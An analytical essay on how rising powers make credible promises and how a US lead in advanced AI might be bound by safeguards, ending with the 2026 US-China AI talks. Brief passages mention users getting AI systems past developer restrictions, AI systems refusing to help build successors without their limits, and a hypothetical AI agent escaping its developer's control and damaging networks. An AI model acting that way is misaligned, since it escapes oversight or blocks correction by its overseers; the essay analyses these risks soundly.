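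Critics think later events have settled that question. From 2013 China built large artificial islands in the South China Sea. In 2015 President Xi Jinping said China did not intend to militarise them, but it later installed missiles on them. China also rejected a 2016 ruling by an international tribunal against its claims there, and has held increasingly large military exercises around Taiwan.

Defenders reply that China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. It has settled most of its land-border disputes peacefully, often accepting less than half of the contested land. Its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea are much older than the phrase "peaceful rise", and other claimants had built on disputed islands before China did. Goddard notes the same disagreement over whether China is challenging American dominance in the region or, as China maintains, restoring an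 older state of affairs.

Chinese policy changed considerably under Xi, who took power in 2012 and had the presidential term limit removed in 2018. But China was already pressing its maritime claims harder by 2009, so the new leader does not explain the whole change. Party records from 2003 might show whether its leaders had always planned to press harder once they could. Kydd's theory suggests a test that does not depend on such records. China could accept limits on landing ships and other invasion forces, which would be a much greater sacrifice if it meant to use them. It will probably refuse because it regards Taiwan as an internal matter and wants the threat of force to remain credible, so a refusal would be weak evidence of its aims elsewhere.

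### Remembered wars and quiet periods

Conclusions about rising powers depend heavily on which cases people count. The political scientist Graham Allison listed sixteen cases from the past five centuries in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and found that twelve ended in war. The four peaceful cases include the rise of the United States and that of Germany after 1990. But historians are drawn to wars, and they may not recognize a rising power that causes no crisis as a case. If Allison's list left out another sixteen peaceful transitions, the share that ended in war would fall from 75% to 37.5%. Scholars have studied the rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914 the most, and have taken nearly all their cases from Europe since the 1820s.

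Quiet periods can mislead in the opposite direction, because when a state is too weak to break a promise, its compliance doesn't show that the promise restrained it. Bismarck's Germany had strong neighbours on both sides, and China in 2003 could not have challenged the American navy. Even Germany's compliance with the 1990 troop limit is weak evidence, since German voters did not want to pay for a larger army after the Cold War.

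The best evidence comes from states that could have broken a promise and had some reason to. Germany has long had the money and skill to build nuclear weapons, but it has kept its promise not to, even as doubts about American protection have grown. The United States broke its promise about the canal through an act of Congress and only later honored it, so its case is less impressive, though perhaps more typical.

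### What made promises last

The promises of 1990 have outlasted Bismarck's assurances partly because they did not depend on one person. Five chancellors have kept them. In Japan, by contrast, the naval treaties lost their force once the politicians who supported them lost control of policy. Germany also gained more from its alliances and trade than it could have by breaking its promises, and its partners could take those benefits away.

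If advanced AI gave one state a very large lead, some of these conditions would weaken.

| What helped a promise last | Example | With a very large lead |
|---|---|---|
| Other states could punish a breach | Germany needs its allies and its European markets | Weakens most, because the leading state needs others less |
| A breach would gain less than it cost | The United States had little to gain by seizing Canada | Weakens if force becomes cheap |
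| Others could see a breach in time | Germany would need years to build a much larger army | Rivals may see the breach but be unable to respond |
| One leader could not easily reverse the policy | German governments share power with parliament and the courts | Could survive, if the leading state's own institutions do |

The second condition requires no outside enforcement, but a huge military lead can undermine it. Suppose a state would gain 5 units by taking some territory but lose 20 in the war. It leaves the territory alone. If a military lead cut the loss to 2, the same state with the same aims would attack. A state that was already very rich might value the territory less, but its rivals could not count on that.

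The leading state's own courts, parliament and voters would then matter more, because they might be the only ones able to stop a leader from breaking a promise. They can do this only while they control the government, and they may not want to protect foreigners. Congress itself broke the canal promise, and Wilson argued for repeal partly because he needed goodwill abroad. A state with a very large lead would need that goodwill less. A change of leader would also be more dangerous than in 1890, when Russia could still turn to France.

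## "Demonstrating Restraint": how a leading AI state might bind itself

If advanced AI gave the United States a very large lead, its rivals could do little to hold it to its promises afterwards. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could bind itself beforehand. The aim is to convince China and other rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made this easy, so that none of them would see a reason to attack first. Patell and Guest think this approach deserves to be weighed against other ways to avoid a preventive war, but they do not claim it is the best one.

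Patell and Guest argue that such reassurance would make the United States itself safer, though some Americans might see it as a gift to adversaries, because a war with a near equal would do the country great harm even if it won. The government's restraint would matter even though companies are building the AI, because the government could buy what they build, and rivals may not see much difference between the two anyway. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its success as a sign of American state power.

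### Why paying to look peaceful does not work

In Patell and Guest's model, a leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The leading state sends a signal, such as a public promise or a payment. The rival then attacks or waits. If it waits, the leading state gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it to dominate the rival.

Suppose that if the rival attacks, each side loses 10 units and the leading state never gains its advantage. If the leading state gains the advantage and dominates the rival, the rival loses 100 units. An aggressive leading state would gain 50 units from domination, and a restrained one would gain nothing. Without a signal of which type it faces, the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of aggression is above 10%, because its expected loss from waiting is then more than 10 units.

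The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in the 1950s that states can make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands, as Reiter recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025). Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), compared this with sinking costs, or incurring a cost now regardless of what happens later. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), pointed out that the two differ in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on its later conduct. These distinctions allow for two more kinds of signal, which he called installment costs and reducible costs.

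The table shows what an aggressive leader would gain by dominating its rival instead of holding back, if the signal costs 60 units.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Gain from dominating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad | 50 |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Running that base | 50 |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation | −10 |
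| Reducible | Now, but it gets the cost back if it keeps its promise | A deposit with a third party | −10 |

Sunk costs and installment costs both fail as signals of restraint because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one by avoiding an attack. A restrained state would pay up to 10 units to avoid an attack that would cost it 10. An aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it also expects to gain 50 later. It will therefore match any payment a restrained one would make, so the rival learns nothing from the payment.

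The gestures that Kydd studied, such as scrapping weapons, can reassure a rival because they hurt an aggressive state more than a peaceful one. But a state that expects AI to give it far better weapons loses little by scrapping its tanks, whatever it intends to do with the new weapons.

Tied hands can work if the penalty for dominating the rival is at least as large as the gain, which is 50 here. Both kinds of state will accept such a penalty to avoid an attack, and neither will then dominate the rival. The penalty solves the commitment problem without solving the information problem, because the rival still does not know which kind of state it faces but no longer needs to.

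Patell and Guest also describe a case in which the penalty does reveal intentions. An aggressive leader may believe that rivals will catch up if it does not use its advantage, and that it would lose more than 10 units as a result. If the penalty is at least 60, such a leader would rather face an attack now than accept the penalty, so its refusal would reveal its aggressive intentions.

A reducible cost must also be at least as large as the gain from domination. But the state incurs it before becoming dominant, so it does not depend on voters or foreign governments being willing and able to punish the state later. Quek's own examples concern threats. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters pays for them now but will suffer less if it carries out its threat to fight. In Patell and Guest's version, the state instead recovers its costs by keeping the peace.

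Quek tested the four kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read about a country that threatened war over territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. The signal cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale.

| Kind of cost | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
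| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at the low level. This mildly supports the idea of a deposit, but the participants judged threats between imaginary countries rather than promises between real ones. The wording also seems to have mattered a good deal, since ratings for costless signals ranged from 3.11 to 4.45.

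### When intentions change

A sincere promise can fail because new leaders take over or because power changes the old ones. Let p be the chance that a restrained state becomes aggressive by the time it has its advantage, c the rival's cost of conflict and V its loss if dominated. Patell and Guest show that the rival waits only if

p ≤ c/V

With c = 10 and V = 100, the limit is 10%. If each new president brought a 5% chance of a turn to aggression, the rival could tolerate two changes of president (a combined chance of just under 10%) but not three (about 14%).

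This limit applies only if the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive leader. A penalty that exceeds the gain from domination would restrain new leaders as much as old ones, though Patell and Guest's appendix seems to apply the limit to such penalties too. However, a new leader may value domination more than the penalty's designers expected. If the old leader valued it at 50 and the new one values it at 80, a penalty of 60 is no longer enough.

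### What could bind the United States?

Patell and Guest suggest some measures that the government could begin soon. They think each would probably be too weak alone, but several together might be enough. They call their other proposals speculative because these need new technology and would limit the country's freedom to act. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today, and are not sure that it should.

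| Measure | What it would bind | How a dominant state could escape | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for sovereignty in model specifications | The government's AI systems | Retrain them or use others | Possible soon as a signal, but not yet as a guarantee |
| Stronger war powers for Congress | The president | Keep the attack secret or deny that it is a war | Possible soon, especially a duty to consult |
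| AI chips held abroad | The government, through what it would lose | Take the chips back or stop needing them | Speculative |
| Weapons that cannot strike first | The armed forces | Build other weapons or fake an attack | Speculative |
| Automatic penalties | The government, through what it would lose | Disable the trigger or build replacements | Speculative |

Diplomacy could support all of these measures, though assurances are easy to give. Patell and Guest think regular talks would help mainly by showing whether American aims were changing and whether rivals believed American promises.

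#### AI that refuses to help

American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, which set out how their AI systems should behave, and train the systems to refuse requests that would violate it. Patell and Guest think this would be a useful signal even if officials could easily get round the restriction. If the refusals were completely reliable and covered every American system, this would be what they call a foreclosure guarantee, which makes domination impossible rather than just harder.

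Nobody knows how to make refusals that reliable. Users often get AI systems to do things the developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its training. A rival would also have to make sure the leading state had no secret systems without the limits. Even an AI system that never helped with weapons might invent something with peaceful uses that the armed forces could turn into a weapon.

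Another problem is that an AI system that respects sovereignty might help build a successor that does not. Developers could try to make each system refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that this would be risky, because people may need to change the goals of a system that turns out to be dangerous, and because someone could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

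#### Asking Congress first

The American Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents often use force without asking Congress. Under the War Powers Resolution, they must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally end hostilities within 60 days unless it approves. Government lawyers have avoided these limits by arguing that the 2011 air strikes on Libya did not count as hostilities and that the 2018 strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense.

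Patell and Guest suggest a law that would make the president consult Congress before using force against another state. Consultation would be most important before a first strike, which they define as an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The law would need careful wording to cover attacks by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A bill introduced in 2014, for example, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

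The rules on covert action leave another gap, because they sometimes let the president tell only eight members of Congress about an operation, or delay telling anyone. Patell and Guest would tighten these rules and stop the Pentagon from hiding AI weapons programmes from all but a few members and staff of its oversight committees.

Even a law without gaps would bind the president only to Congress, which might itself favour domination. Voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to China, particularly if the United States gains from it. The evidence on such punishment is mixed. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment that found that the risk to a country's reputation can make its assurances more believable. But Quek cites a study of a dozen great-power crises that found little sign that fear of a public backlash was crucial in any of them.

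#### Chips as hostages

The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest see an advantage over depositing money with the host. The host would have to return the money at some point, so an aggressive state could wait until then to attack. Chips can stay abroad indefinitely and still do useful work.

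A dominant state might also take its chips back by force. If it has a chance s of succeeding, the deposit m must satisfy

m(1 − s) ≥ G

where G is the gain from domination. With a gain of 50, a deposit of 50 is enough if recovery is impossible. The deposit must be 100 if the chance of recovery is 50%, and 500 if the chance is 90%. Patell and Guest note that the state would at least have to attack the rival and the host at the same time, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it learned of the attack.

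A deposit may also bind a state less as the economy grows. One worth 5% of today's national income would be worth only 0.5% if national income grew tenfold. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit over time or, very speculatively, including historical treasures, which AI cannot make more plentiful.

Chips have a weakness as hostages because they matter most before the state gains its advantage. Once AI has designed a decisive weapon and factories have built it, the state may be able to use the weapon without the chips. The host could also be tempted to seize valuable chips even if the United States kept its promise. The arrangement would be safer if the host could destroy the chips but not run its own programs on them.

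#### Weapons that can only defend

In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use for attack. Patell and Guest give the example of a missile that disables itself if it enters a rival's airspace. The armed forces already accept some limits of this kind, such as locks that stop anyone from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation. But those locks restrain individuals, not the government that owns the weapons.

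Weapons with built-in limits would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, and rivals would have to check that nobody had removed the limits or secretly built other weapons. A limit based on location is fairly simple, because the missile only has to detect its own position. A limit against striking first is harder, because the weapon has to determine who started the war. The United States might fake an attack on itself to unlock such weapons, while a rival might try to hide a real attack to keep them locked.

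Even weapons that can only defend may help an aggressor. A missile defence that fires only at incoming missiles would also stop a rival's retaliation after an American attack by other means. This was one reason the superpowers limited such defences in 1972. A missile defence would reassure a nuclear rival only if it let that rival's retaliation through, and few governments would pay for one that did.

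#### Penalties that impose themselves

The United States could also arrange for some of its own assets to stop working if it struck first. For example, a switch might cut the power to important military data centres. This would not depend on voters caring about foreigners or on a small host country standing up to a superpower.

The government could get round the switch by building data centres without one. Patell and Guest suggest that discovering such a data centre might also trigger the penalty, though they consider this even more speculative. A severe penalty would make the United States more afraid that a rival could trigger it with false evidence.

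### The "snapback" of sanctions on Iran

Patell and Guest compare automatic penalties to part of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under the deal, the United Nations lifted sanctions and Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. If any participant reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). Russia could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but under this rule Britain or France could veto the resolution needed to stop the old ones from returning.

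Britain, France and Germany reported a breach by Iran on 28 August 2025. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, the three countries said Iran did not engage seriously with the offer, while Iran's foreign minister said Iran had made good proposals of its own. On 19 September, only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, short of the nine needed. Another attempt that month failed, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

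The trigger had worked, but enforcing the sanctions proved difficult. Russia and China denied that the three European countries had the right to use it, and they have treated the sanctions as invalid. The committee that should oversee the sanctions still had no chair a year later, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The Council never appointed the experts who should have monitored the sanctions, because all its members had to agree on the names. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the experts' mandate, as Nichols reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (2026). An American government editorial published by VOA accuses Russia of violating the sanctions by sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026.

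The penalty was never fully automatic, because a government had to start the process. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* quotes France as saying that Iran had stopped keeping its commitments in 2019, but the Europeans waited until less than two months before their right to restore the sanctions was due to expire. Meanwhile, the threat of sanctions had not kept Iran within the limits. The mechanism also could penalize only Iran. The United States faced no automatic penalty when it left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions on Iran, and China blamed this withdrawal for the crisis.

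A power switch would avoid some of these failures, since it would not need a committee or the cooperation of Russia and China. But Iran was too weak to stop the vote, whereas a dominant United States might be able to disable the switch. Patell and Guest are unsure whether such a system should include a way to halt the penalty, like the one the Security Council vote provided. A way to halt it could let a dominant state escape the penalty, but without one a false alarm might be disastrous.

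### How much reassurance is enough?

Patell and Guest accept that these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But they think a real government would be much less certain. It might doubt that such an advantage was possible, that the United States would gain it, or that American leaders would want to threaten its survival. A modest safeguard could then be enough to keep it from attacking.

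The earlier example shows how much difference these doubts make. The rival still attacks if the overall chance of domination is above 10%.

| Chance that the United States gains the advantage | Chance that it then wants to dominate | Risk without safeguards | Highest acceptable chance that the safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| 30% | 40% | 12% | 83% |
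| 20% | 40% | 8% | No safeguards needed |

Rivals might also expect to catch up eventually, so a promise would not have to last forever. These are good reasons to think imperfect safeguards could help prevent a war, especially between nuclear powers, where an attack could lead to losses of far more than 10 units.

Safeguards strong enough to prevent a war might do little to stop sabotage, such as cyberattacks on data centres, because the attacker loses much less by sabotage than by war. If the rival lost 2 units by sabotage, and sabotage was just as sure to work, the acceptable risk would fall from 10% to 2%. In the second row, the safeguards could then fail no more than 8% of the time.

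Some safeguards could also increase the fear they are meant to reduce. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI weapons might suggest that the United States expected to have such weapons soon. If a safeguard halves the chance of domination but doubles the rival's estimate of the chance that a decisive advantage is coming, the two effects cancel out. Patell and Guest expect the benefits to be larger, because a new rule is only weak evidence that such an advantage is near.

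### Two other kinds of restraint

Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" differently in *AI and Grand Strategy*, published in January 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They mean an old school of American foreign policy that favours fewer military commitments abroad. They think it suits the AI era because AI will mainly change economic power and nuclear weapons already keep the United States safe. They do not see China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat. Washington could therefore, in their view, rely less on punitive trade measures and more on investment at home and secure supplies from abroad.

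Such a policy might calm China, particularly if it led to looser export controls. But it is a choice about American interests, not a promise to anyone, and the next president could drop it. CSIS also wants the United States to strive for global leadership in AI, which is what worries Beijing. The argument depends on nuclear deterrence surviving advanced AI. If it does, China is fairly safe from an American lead too, and needs less reassurance. Otherwise, reducing American commitments abroad would not make China safe.

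Mazarr proposes something closer to a bargain, in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington would make its promise a public doctrine, and the two countries could also work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He adds that the United States should use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that it does not seem to want to subjugate others.

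The promise not to attack restrains whichever state fears falling behind, while the promise Patell and Guest discuss restrains the state that pulls ahead. Each promise would make the other easier to give, but they would have to be kept at different times. If China expected to fall behind, it would have to give up sabotage now, while sabotage might still work. The United States would have to keep its promise later, when China might no longer be able to punish it for breaking its word.

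Mazarr's plan relies on promises, but also on staying level in AI and being able to retaliate against any attack. Patell and Guest do not study measures that preserve a balance of power, but in their model such measures would reduce the gain from domination, so a smaller penalty would be enough. If the gain were 5 units instead of 50, the ordinary damage to trade and reputation from breaking a promise might deter even an aggressive leader.

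## The 2026 talks between the United States and China

Patell and Guest and Mazarr discuss promises that the United States and China might make about AI. The two governments made a few in 2026, after their leaders met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. American officials, at least, expected AI to change the balance of power between the two countries. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

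Rivals in this position should find it easy to make promises that help both of them regardless of who is ahead, but much harder to make any that would restrain the eventual winner. The 2026 promises have fit this pattern so far.

### The September texts

In May the two governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety and to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts of the summit and found that they meant different things by that phrase, with Washington promoting a set of deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine.

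Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced more definite terms. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has nearly the same wording.

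According to the White House, the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", which is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese text calls it AI throughout. Neither text defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. That would have given the channel a narrower purpose.

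The Chinese text adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

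### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that Trump had given no details of the guardrails.

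Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI. Xi called on the two countries to deal with AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

The most specific promise came the next day, when Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. By the end of November, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026,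 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports an agreement to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship. Xi's public statements about human control express a general principle, so the claim that China made a promise about its armed forces depends mainly on Bessent's interview.

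In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The 2026 promise would cover many more weapons, but it is harder to hold anyone to it.

### Which problem does each promise address?

| Promise | Where it comes from | What it could prevent | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
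| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both September texts | Misjudging the other side's AI or plans | Any duty except to meet |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both September texts | Mistaking an accident for an attack | A definition of an incident and a duty to report one |
| Memorandum on military crises | China's September text | Misreading military moves in a crisis | Published terms |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's November speech | Releasing a model whose dangers nobody noticed | Agreed tests and access to models |
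| "Guardrails" | Trump's remarks in Shenzhen | Unclear | Any published content |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview | Fighting that AI starts or escalates | A definition, checks and a penalty |

The first four mostly address information problems. The incident channel is the clearest case, and some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States and the Soviet Union set up the actual hotline, a pair of teleprinter links, in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Americans had taken nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages.

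The United States and the Soviet Union first used the hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of 1967. Israel attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, which the Israeli government said was a mistake, and the United States sent aircraft towards the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

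An AI channel could help in the same way if, say, an American AI agent escaped its developer's control and damaged Chinese computer networks. A message calling the damage an accident would prove little, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. A warning sent before the damage could be more informative. Suppose China at first sees a 40% chance that the damage is deliberate. It expects an innocent American government to warn it beforehand 60% of the time, and a guilty one only 10% of the time, since a warning would help China stop the attack. China should then lower its estimate to 10% if a warning comes and raise it to 60% if none does.

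The channel could therefore quickly clear a government that noticed the problem in time, but an innocent government that failed to notice it could look worse than if there were no channel. This is a reason for the two sides to agree beforehand on which incidents each can be expected to detect.

A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

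The dialogue could give each side a better idea of the other's progress. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials value it partly for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can see this too, which gives Chinese officials a reason to say little, much as states resist intrusive inspections. Shared testing methods might be more useful in the long run, because any later agreement to limit AI capabilities would need both countries to measure them the same way.

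### A person in the loop

The promise about military decisions is different because it would restrict what each side does, and it has its own commitment problem. In peacetime both governments want control over their weapons, so they have good reason to keep people involved even without a promise. In a war, however, a government would be tempted to break the promise if forces that waited for human approval were losing to forces that did not.

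A rival might not notice if a state removed the step that requires human approval from a weapon, because this could require only a software change and the missile or drone would look the same from outside. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI in weapons to remain hard to verify even after inspectors can check data centres.

"Involved" could also mean very little. An officer who approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have less than a minute and a half for each, and both governments could still truthfully say that a human had made every decision. A stricter promise might set a minimum review time or apply only to a few kinds of attack, such as strikes on nuclear forces and their command systems. The other side would still need a way to check it.

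Even a perfectly kept promise of this sort would leave most of the power shift in place. A country with much better AI could still use it to design weapons, find targets and plan a campaign, and then have a general approve the attack.

The announced terms do not limit how far or how fast either country's AI can advance, and they set no penalty for a later breach. They also do not provide for sharing chips or the most capable models, although an exchange of testing methods would share some knowledge about safety. Better communication could prevent a war started by mistake, but not one caused by the power shift itself.

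### Could small promises lead to larger ones?

The summits look more promising as the start of a process. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). After the May summit, an article from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. China has officially described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

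Cold War agreements are a hopeful precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, and that August they joined Britain in signing a treaty banning most nuclear tests. In 1971 they promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 1972 they agreed to limit missiles and missile defences.

But the hotline probably did not cause the test ban. It began working on 30 August 1963, more than three weeks after the ban was signed, so the two governments' fright over the Cuban missile crisis better explains both agreements. The test ban also covered explosions that each side could mostly detect from outside the other's territory, while a secret advance in AI would be harder to detect.

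The nine years between the hotline and the missile limits are less encouraging still. In that time the Soviet Union went from about 100 intercontinental missiles to about 1,500, and the limits came only after it had roughly caught up with the United States. So talking did not stop the power shift, and the shift may have made the limits easier to accept. If AI develops quickly, the United States and China may not have nine years. But if their AI stays about equally capable, limits may suit both of them much sooner.

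### Competition during the talks

Sceptics can point out that Washington's new rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. The two governments were also still arguing over whether Chinese developers had copied American models.

A few days earlier, the United States and eight partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement to protect the supply chains behind AI. The other signatories were Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports ten signatories instead of nine. An American official expected Germany, Sweden, the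 Netherlands and the European Commission to join the following week.

The signatories will identify infrastructure vulnerable to Chinese interference and coordinate its protection. They also promised to guard AI technologies that could give other states a military or intelligence advantage if acquired illegally. These measures could make an American lead longer and harder to disrupt, which a declining China would fear. So far, though, the accord also consists largely of plans to talk. It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

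The talks could still have value despite the competition between the two countries, since the superpowers also kept building missiles after 1963. But American officials have been fairly open about the limits of what they want. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A government that expected to gain from the power shift would act this way.

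China's warmer language is weak evidence of restraint. Joint rules would constrain the leader more than the follower, so a country that is behind has an interest in supporting them whatever it plans to do later. Beijing could give stronger evidence by offering something that would still limit China if it caught up, such as inspections of its data centres.

Trump and Xi planned to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami, where agreeing on a written definition of an AI incident would be modest progress. A government's response to the first serious incident may show more about its sincerity than any text. Promptly reporting a dangerous failure in one of its own models would embarrass the government and expose a weakness to its rival, so a government interested only in appearances would be tempted to keep quiet.
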